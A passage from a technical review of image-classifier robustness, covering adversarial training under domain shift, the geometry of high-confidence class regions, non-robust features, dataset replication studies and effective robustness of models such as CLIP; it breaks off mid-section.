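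The designs also differ in ways that should favour Alhamoud and colleagues. Their networks trained on several domains, so training searched the neighbourhoods of a wider range of pictures, whereas those in *OODRobustBench* trained on one source. Alhamoud and colleagues also used a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget and half of the usual ImageNet one, though they report similar trends at 4/255. Neither paper varies these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

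The papers agree that TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training on every new domain, as it did on the training domains. TRADES had lower clean accuracy than PGD training on most of the new domains, and neither method beat ordinary training on clean images from a new domain.

TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, is the exception, which the paper's summary does not mention. Robust accuracy at a new location was 4.0%, even though the networks had been trained on several other locations. This is partly because they often failed to recognise the animals even without an attack, with a clean accuracy of only 27.5%. But robust accuracy was also only about a seventh of clean accuracy, compared with roughly two thirds to three quarters in the other four datasets.

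Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the top class has probability p_A among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the label, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. Unlike the objective of adversarial training, this guarantee applies around the image being classified, wherever it came from. It guarantees only that the label is stable, so a wrong label on an unfamiliar image can be certified too. On PACS, the average radius fell by only about 6% in a new domain. In a new hospital, the drop was about four times as large.

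Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether the Fréchet inception distance between the training domains and a new domain could predict the loss of certified robustness, and found no useful relation. Photographs were the furthest from the other PACS domains by this measure, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. To find out how robust an adversarially trained classifier is on its own scans, a hospital would have to attack the classifier on those scans.

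## Measurements of how much of image space a network assigns to each class

Shifted datasets and new attacks test classifiers on or near recognisable pictures, which make up almost none of image space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure how networks classify the rest. They examined each class's high-confidence region, the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with a probability of at least 0.9. They argue that these regions extend in so many directions that almost every image lies close to all of them, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

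### Sampling a region nobody can list

Salvatore and colleagues sampled up to a million images from a region by gradient ascent, a method Nguyen and colleagues had also used to make fooling images. Each search started from fresh random static, kept every pixel value between 0 and 1, and stopped as soon as the network gave the chosen class a probability of 0.9.

They then estimated in how many directions the samples spread out. The participation ratio does this from the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular axes chosen so that the first captures as much of the spread as possible, the second as much of the remainder as possible, and so on:

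$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 13²/103, or about 1.6, because the samples lie roughly along a line. Four equal variances give 4²/4 = 4.

A second estimate, called 2NN, uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The typical ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten, and close to 1 in a thousand. Even a million samples are too sparse for this method in very high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

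### Thousands of dimensions, compared with about ten

These are the participation ratios for ordinary networks and for real photographs of a class:

| Network | Coordinates per image | High-confidence region | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
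| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The word "exponential" in the title refers to volume. A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10^921 in 3,060 dimensions.

CLIP gives no class probabilities, so Salvatore and colleagues defined a caption's region as the images that match it with a score of at least 0.6. The region for a caption of random letters had as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. Real photographs score only about 0.3 on captions like "a photo of a bedroom", so the region for that caption contains hardly any photographs of bedrooms. The experiment shows that CLIP can score noise far above any photograph, as Freiberger and colleagues had found, but it doesn't measure the set of images that a user would get by searching for bedrooms with CLIP.

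### Fewer dimensions in more robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with a lower participation ratio. The ratio was about 250 for the most robust networks, still 25 times the figure for photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend at a confidence threshold of 0.8.

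The samples also changed. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all its samples looked like noise. Another network, with 71% robust accuracy, had recognisable samples for horses, dogs and deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Its other classes had higher ratios and unrecognisable samples. The researchers judged the samples themselves, from a few pictures per class, but the result is striking because the search started from static and did not reward realistic pictures.

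The search never reached the threshold for the horse class of the network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, or for the dog class of another highly robust network. The results therefore leave out two of the hardest regions to reach.

### From dimension to distance

A simple model connects the number of dimensions to vulnerability. Suppose that a region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in an image cube with D dimensions. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, a random image has to cross the whole gap. In the other d directions, it only has to reach the ellipsoid's edge. The average squared distance is therefore about

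$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to be zero, a CIFAR-10 region with 3,060 dimensions is at a squared distance of only 2 from a random image. With 250 dimensions the figure is 470, and with 10 it is 510.

The measured distances followed this pattern. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the final sample was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. The average can exceed the model's maximum of 512 because gradient ascent doesn't take the shortest route. Distances were slightly shorter for searches that started from photographs.

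These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of why robust networks still fail. According to the model, shrinking a region from 250 dimensions to 10 would barely move it further away, so the best networks should already have most of the available benefit. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, but an attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. Attacks within that budget still fool the best networks on about a quarter of test images. The search may have missed a closer confident image, but these attacks can succeed without one, because they only have to make some wrong label the most likely, and a confidence of 40% can be enough for that.

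### What the starting noise contributes

Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, but sampling error lowers its measured participation ratio slightly, to about 3,063 for a million images. The figure for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060. On ImageNet, a million noise images would give about 131,000, and the reported figure is "over 130,000". For ordinary networks, the measurement therefore gave roughly the participation ratio of the noise used as input.

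This is expected if the search stops after a tiny step. If the search instead started from images of a single flat colour, the starting points would differ in only three numbers and have a participation ratio of 3. A short search from those images would end with a ratio not far above 3, even though the network and the region are the same.

The result for ordinary networks still means that a small change to nearly any image of static can make the network confidently classify it as "cat", "truck" or "frog". Meinke and Hein's attacks on noise images had already suggested this.

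It also means that dimension and distance aren't independent measurements. A short search leaves the noise almost unchanged, which guarantees a high participation ratio, so part of the correlation between dimension and distance is built into the method. A long search, however, doesn't guarantee a low ratio. If a class's score depended on a single weighted sum of the pixels, every sample might have to move far in the same direction, but the samples would still vary in all the others. The low ratios for robust networks are therefore more informative than the high ratios for ordinary ones. They show that the search added large variations in a few directions, and some of these variations looked like animals.

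A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume either. For example, the set of all CIFAR-sized images with an average pixel value between 0.49995 and 0.50005 extends in all directions but one. A typical noise image is only about 0.3 away from this set, yet the set fills less than 1% of the cube. Narrowing the limits can make the volume arbitrarily small while barely changing the participation ratio or the distance.

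A low participation ratio doesn't imply a thin region. If the samples kept all of their starting noise and also varied strongly in ten directions, with an extra variance of 6.4 in each, the participation ratio would be only about 230. This may be why the two estimates disagree for some recognisable classes. The region with a participation ratio of 133 has a 2NN estimate of 2,138, which would be consistent with samples that are pictures of dogs covered in noise.

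Volume is easier to estimate by drawing random images and counting how many the network labels with high confidence for each class than by searching. In the noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, "frog" was a common confident label and "airplane" never appeared. The regions of different classes can evidently differ greatly in volume, and a search that always continues until it succeeds does not show this difference.

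### How large is the human region?

Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images that a network accepts as a cat with a collection of cat photographs. But people also accept images that nobody has photographed. Most people would still see a cat in a photograph of one if every pixel value changed by up to 8 out of 255. So the set of images that people accept as a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, in the strict sense.

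Slight noise barely changes the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the largest variances. For images with the pixel variance of CIFAR-10, random changes of up to 8 steps raise the ratio only from 10 to about 10.1. The 2NN estimate is more sensitive to noise. If the collection contains many noisy copies of each photograph, each image's nearest neighbours are other copies of the same photograph, so the method measures the noise.

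Larger changes affect both. If each photograph were shrunk to a quarter of the picture's area and surrounded by random noise, people could still recognise many of the objects, but the participation ratio would rise to about 230. This is close to the 250 of the most robust networks, so the claim that those networks remain "exponentially misaligned" with people depends heavily on which images are chosen to represent what people recognise. The contrast between people and ordinary networks is more secure, because people recognise nothing in those networks' samples.

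### Cutting through the regions

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had measured the same regions by starting from a training photograph of another class instead of noise. They allowed the search to move only within a random flat slice of image space that passed through the photograph. Two flat objects usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a line almost always meets a plane but almost always misses another line. The lowest-dimensional slice in which the search succeeds therefore gives an estimate of the region's dimension.

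For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50% for every class, so each class's region had more than 3,000 dimensions. This separate method supports the high figure for ordinary networks, although its estimate also depends on how wide the region appears from the starting photograph.

Fort and colleagues, however, found that wider networks and networks trained on more images had higher-dimensional regions and were more accurate. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and other corruptions. Averaging several networks was the only improvement they tested that raised accuracy while lowering the dimension. Robustness to random corruption is different from robustness to attacks, so these findings don't contradict the 2026 result, but they show that better networks don't always have lower-dimensional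 regions.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed one photograph, for example of a goose, towards another, for example of a dog. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would have altered the network's confidence in "goose", then made a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final images looked almost exactly like the dog, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled them "goose" with near-certainty. Their pixel values differed from those of the real dog photograph by about 2 levels on average. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average difference was about 7 levels, and the images still looked like the dog.

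They then tested mixtures of the goose photograph and two such final images, which form a triangle in image space. Across such triangles, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.56 in the starting photograph's class ("goose" in this example), and the adversarially trained one had 0.83. Adversarial training therefore made this network confident over more of the space between photographs, well beyond the changes it had trained on. For DeiT-S, a small transformer, average confidence instead fell from 0.68 with ordinary training to 0.59 with adversarial training. Triangles between photographs are a tiny part of image space, but wrong labels matter there because people can see the dog.

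### Does a smaller region make a network more robust?

The 18 networks differ in many ways besides the dimension of their regions, including how confident they are. Robust networks are less confident even on real photographs, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes many photographs that they label correctly. Dividing all of a network's logits by two would shrink its regions further without changing its labels or robust accuracy. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold according to its confidence on real photographs.

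To show that the regions cause the vulnerability, an experiment would have to shrink them without training on attacked photographs, then measure robust accuracy. ACET, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on noise, comes fairly close. It removed most of the images near noise that the network classified confidently, but it lowered confidence on attacked photographs much less.

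### The number of pixels

Older theories blame the dimension of the image instead of the dimension of the network's regions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. If a network assigns less than half of the image cube to a class, the share of that class's images that it either mislabels or can be made to mislabel by a change of L2 size ε is at least

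$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a change of size 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of images. That is a tiny change when there are thousands of pixel values. But if the images of a class are packed into a very small part of the cube, U is enormous and the formula guarantees nothing.

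Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes are packed in this way, and increasingly so at higher resolutions, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. But when they scaled the same photographs to several sizes, attacks became easier as the number of pixels rose, for both ordinary and more robust networks. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues also predicts this increase in vulnerability, since small aligned changes add up over more coordinates.

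### Useful patterns that people don't see

A different explanation starts from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really do help to predict the class. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. It is useful but non-robust if

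$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where δ is any change within the budget. So the feature points to the correct class on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. A pixel that is slightly brighter in one class than in the other is a simple example. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features, because the loss depends only on whether they help.

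Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such patterns. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a randomly chosen label, then stored it with that label. To people, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "truck" and ships labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint changes must therefore have carried information about what real trucks and cats look like.

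In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

This also explains why adversarial examples often fool other networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar faint patterns. The geometric account does not obviously explain the 63.3%. If an attack only pushed an image into the nearest part of an enormous region, there would be no reason to expect a second network to learn anything about real photographs from the change.

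Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues used a method by Nakkiran to make adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these examples reached 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy in the two versions, about as good as guessing. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label on about 86% of them, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label after the same changes. Crawford and colleagues call the fragile examples adversarial bugs.

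To measure how common bugs are, they compared the average output of four other networks before and after each successful attack. They counted the attack as a bug if that output changed by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs with a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% were with the usual budget of 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, 37% were bugs at 8/255. The faint patterns therefore explain nearly all successful attacks on ordinary networks at the usual budget, but a smaller share of those on adversarially trained networks.

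Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone.

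Removing non-robust features from the training data has worked less well than Ilyas and colleagues first reported. They rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and found that ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the resulting network classified 42.2% of images correctly against attacks of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also shifted the outputs of other networks trained on the same rebuilt images, so the network had apparently learned new non-robust features from images built to exclude them.

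Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why the whole high-confidence region shrinks in robust networks. But a participation ratio of 250 is compatible with a region that still extends in every direction, which weakens the objection. A network that ignores faint patterns would classify an image the same way with or without them, so the search would have to add large, visible patterns to raise the network's confidence. That would lower the participation ratio and occasionally produce a recognisable horse.

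## Surveys of what benchmark accuracy predicts on new images

Surveys of hundreds of networks show that accuracy on a standard test set is a good guide to which classifier will do better on new images, provided that those images differ only mildly from the test images and the networks learned from similar data. Under those conditions, a hospital could use test accuracy to choose between two classifiers for its own scans, but not to predict how often the chosen one will be right. Test accuracy also doesn't indicate how confident a classifier will be on an image that belongs to no class, such as a blank one, or how it will handle images that someone has altered or searched for to make it fail.

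### New test sets made to the old recipe

Recht and colleagues, whose new ImageNet photographs lowered the best network's accuracy by 11 points, also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set. They drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. They then tested a decade's worth of classifiers, including some methods older than deep networks, on both new test sets.

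| Test set | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
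| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every classifier lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. Two straight lines summarise the results well, with all figures in per cent:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \mathrm{new} = 1.69 \times \mathrm{original} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \mathrm{new} = 1.11 \times \mathrm{original} - 20.2$$

An ImageNet network with 80% on the original photographs should get 68.6% on the new ones, and one with 70% should get 57.5%.

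Both slopes are greater than 1, so better networks lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, and Recht and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with accuracy. But the best CIFAR-10 network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random features' error rate less than doubled.

### Too much practice, or harder photographs?

The slopes make it unlikely that accuracy fell on the new images because researchers had tuned their networks to the old ones. Researchers had spent almost ten years choosing designs and settings by their scores on the same test images, and the newest networks had the most tuning behind them. If tuning explained the drop, these networks should have gained on the old images without gaining much on the new ones, and the slopes would be below 1. Recht and colleagues concede, however, that tuning could have caused about the same drop in accuracy for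 every network.

Accuracy also depended on which photographs were chosen. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked at least ten paid annotators per image to pick out the photographs that showed a given class. The share of annotators who picked an image is its selection frequency. It averaged 0.71 for the original photographs and 0.73 for the new ones, which the researchers had chosen to match. They also made two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates. On the set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, networks scored only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set, and on the set with an average of 0.93 they scored 2.1 points higher. All three new sets held correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks in the survey that came after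 AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would pick an image. They compare the problem to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping only those that land heads every time. The kept coins look the same as coins with heads on both sides, but ten more flips would show the difference. Candidate photographs from Flickr probably fit their labels less well than ImageNet photographs, which had already passed a selection. A Flickr photograph with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency to have a true frequency below 0.75.

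In a simplified version of the problem with n annotators, the true selection frequencies s in the new test set follow a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}(s)$$

The constants α and β describe the distribution of the Flickr candidates' frequencies. If both are 2 and there are ten annotators, 29% of the new test set is no better than unselected Flickr photographs.

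Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators. On average, 85.2% of annotators judged that an original photograph matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new one, so the new photographs were harder. After the researchers corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Most of the drop in accuracy therefore probably came from photographs that were harder than anyone had intended. This makes the drop weaker evidence of a flaw in the networks, but it should not reassure anyone who uses them. A gap of under five points in selection frequency went with a loss of about eight points of accuracy, and users can't match the difficulty of incoming images to a benchmark. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also cites a study in which people labelled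 the two test sets about equally well, so the extra difficulty seems to affect networks more than people.

### Why the order survives

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how every network could lose accuracy without changing places. Each image has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

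$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, a network with skill 1.5 drops from 86% to 76% accuracy, and one with skill 0.5 drops from 64% to 50%. The more skilled network always stays ahead. When the two accuracies are converted to the probit scale (the inverse of Φ) and plotted against each other, the networks lie exactly on a straight line. The model assumes that all networks find the same images hard. Recht and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

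*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) checked how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. The table gives R² on the probit scale. R² is 1 if the line predicts accuracy on the new images perfectly and 0 if it is no help.

| Training images | New images | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
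| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other places, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other places, networks without pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

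Enlarging a network, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind moved it along the line and not above it. (These are accuracies without an attack. For robust accuracy, the trend under shift has a different slope and its own exceptions.)

### Where the line breaks

Noise is a surprising exception to the trend, since fog barely disturbs it. When Miller and colleagues replaced plain Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This noise varies most in the directions in which photographs do. How a shift changes the statistics of the images therefore matters, and a shift that is easy to describe isn't necessarily mild.

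A more worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours. Networks with 95% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from another hospital. Averaging the accuracy of each type of network over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on new images can even fall as accuracy on the original test set rises. They explain this with spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, but the new images have the backgrounds swapped. The more a network relies on backgrounds, the higher it scores on the original test set and the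 lower on the new images.

They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, retrained the last layer of each with different random seeds, and measured accuracy after each of ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, versions with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to do worse at a new hospital. The pattern was faint because accuracies at the training hospitals differed little. It became obvious when they trained 24 last layers at once and penalized them for relying on the same features as each other. Four of five other datasets also showed some downward trend.

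Earlier surveys could miss the downward trend because they compared finished networks. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions from the tenth pass and put all ten networks in one plot, the trend disappeared. Engineers commonly save whichever version scores highest on familiar images, and on data like these, that means discarding the version that would have worked best on new images. Teney and colleagues accept that shifts severe enough to swap such associations might be rare.

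Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which networks with higher benchmark accuracy did better on new images when few labels were wrong, but worse when many were. This reversal appeared only if the networks had fitted the wrong labels completely, and stopping training early prevented it.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a set of new images will be an exception to the usual trend, because methods for estimating accuracy without labels are least reliable on the exceptions. When the trend holds, the rate at which two networks agree on new images follows the same line as accuracy, so engineers can estimate accuracy without labelling those images. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that spurious features bend the relation into a moon shape and that agreement then lies above accuracy,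 so the estimate would be too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under shift, likewise reports that current methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

### Effective robustness

If better networks do better on new images anyway, a high score on a shifted test set may come from general quality and not from any special resistance to shift. Taori and colleagues separate the two. They fit a curve β to ordinary networks, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images for any accuracy on the original ones. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

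$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{original}}(f)\big)$$

The best version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly labels 76.2% of ImageNet photographs and 70.1% of the rebuilt set. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%, on the rebuilt set. CLIP's effective robustness on that set is the difference, about 5.7 points.

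No network in the survey by Taori and colleagues, which predates CLIP, came close to this on the rebuilt set. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, and 86 of the networks had some feature meant to make them robust. On the rebuilt set and similar collections of new photographs, almost all of these lay on the line. Among networks at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and their gains were small. The largest were 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained on 300 million Google images scored 0.2 points below the line.

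Resistance to artificial changes poorly predicted performance on new photographs. Among the non-standard networks, effective robustness on the rebuilt set had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 with effective robustness to gradient-based attacks.

Adversarial training did improve effective robustness on video. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on single frames with accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points higher than expected on one such dataset. But they were less accurate on single frames, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version. A network can therefore have high effective robustness and still be a worse choice than an ordinary one. Adversarial training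 was more successful on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points higher than expected there, and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without the defence.

### Odd angles and hand-picked failures

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are harder than the rebuilt set, for different reasons. For ObjectNet, paid contributors photographed household objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Accuracy is much lower on ObjectNet, but it still follows a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.95 in the survey by Taori and colleagues.

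ImageNet-A contains photographs of 200 classes, selected from a large number of labelled downloads because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. This selection, more than the photographs themselves, explains why scores on ImageNet-A don't follow the linear relation with ImageNet accuracy. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is the rate for guessing. Above that point, scores rise by at least 8 points for every point gained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million extra images, reached 84.9% on ImageNet-A but only 68.5% on ObjectNet, which nobody had filtered against a particular network. A score near zero on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't mean that the photographs are exceptionally hard, because the ResNet-50 would score zero on any set of its own mistakes.

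### What broad pretraining changed

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, without training on ImageNet's labels. Radford and colleagues (2021) compared it with EfficientNet-L2 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They also used the ImageNet training set to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors.

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP, captions only | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet |
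| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| Sketches | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |

On ImageNet, EfficientNet-L2 leads the captions-only version of CLIP by 12 points, but CLIP is more accurate on ObjectNet, renditions and sketches. On ObjectNet, 2.3 of CLIP's points come from using that dataset's own class names, too few to explain its lead. Ranking by ImageNet accuracy is therefore reliable only among networks with similar training data. This is a serious limit because buyers now often compare models trained on entirely different collections.

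Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and nearly 6 on the rebuilt set, but lowered it on the other four sets. Its effective robustness on the rebuilt set fell from 5.7 points to about 1, measured against the same line. Radford and colleagues describe this benefit as almost entirely gone after full fitting. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), however, reports that several CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept a significant part of their advantage over networks trained only on ImageNet.

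In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately tested several ways in which CLIP differs from earlier networks. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The model trained on text showed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet networks, so learning from language gave it no extra robustness. In the reverse experiment, they replaced the captions of web photographs with class labels, which they derived from the captions by simple word matching. A model trained on these labels performed as well as one trained by CLIP's method. They conclude that the variety of the images makes CLIP robust,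 and that captions help only because they make varied images easy to collect.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes at least part of CLIP's robustness to overlap between its training data and the test sets. Radford and colleagues had looked for near-duplicates and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets. This overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, though their detector may have missed some duplicates. But the ObjectNet photographs appeared after they had collected their data, so duplicates cannot explain CLIP's 72.3% accuracy on ObjectNet.

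CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on having seen similar images in training, as its results on handwritten digits show. CLIP's 400 million training images included almost nothing like the MNIST digits. It labelled 88% of the digits correctly, while a linear classifier working on raw pixels managed 92.5%. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that most images will resemble something in it.

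### More data or bigger models?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs with random colour changes, patterned masks and corruptions such as fog, and also used the renditions of ImageNet-R. For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of images it labelled correctly before the change and mislabelled after it. The term "attack" is loose here, because they did not use the models' gradients to search for the worst change. The results therefore belong with those on corruptions and shifted photographs.

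Fitted separately, the average success rates in per cent were

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.5 - 3.2\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}) \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = 141.2 - 13.4\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

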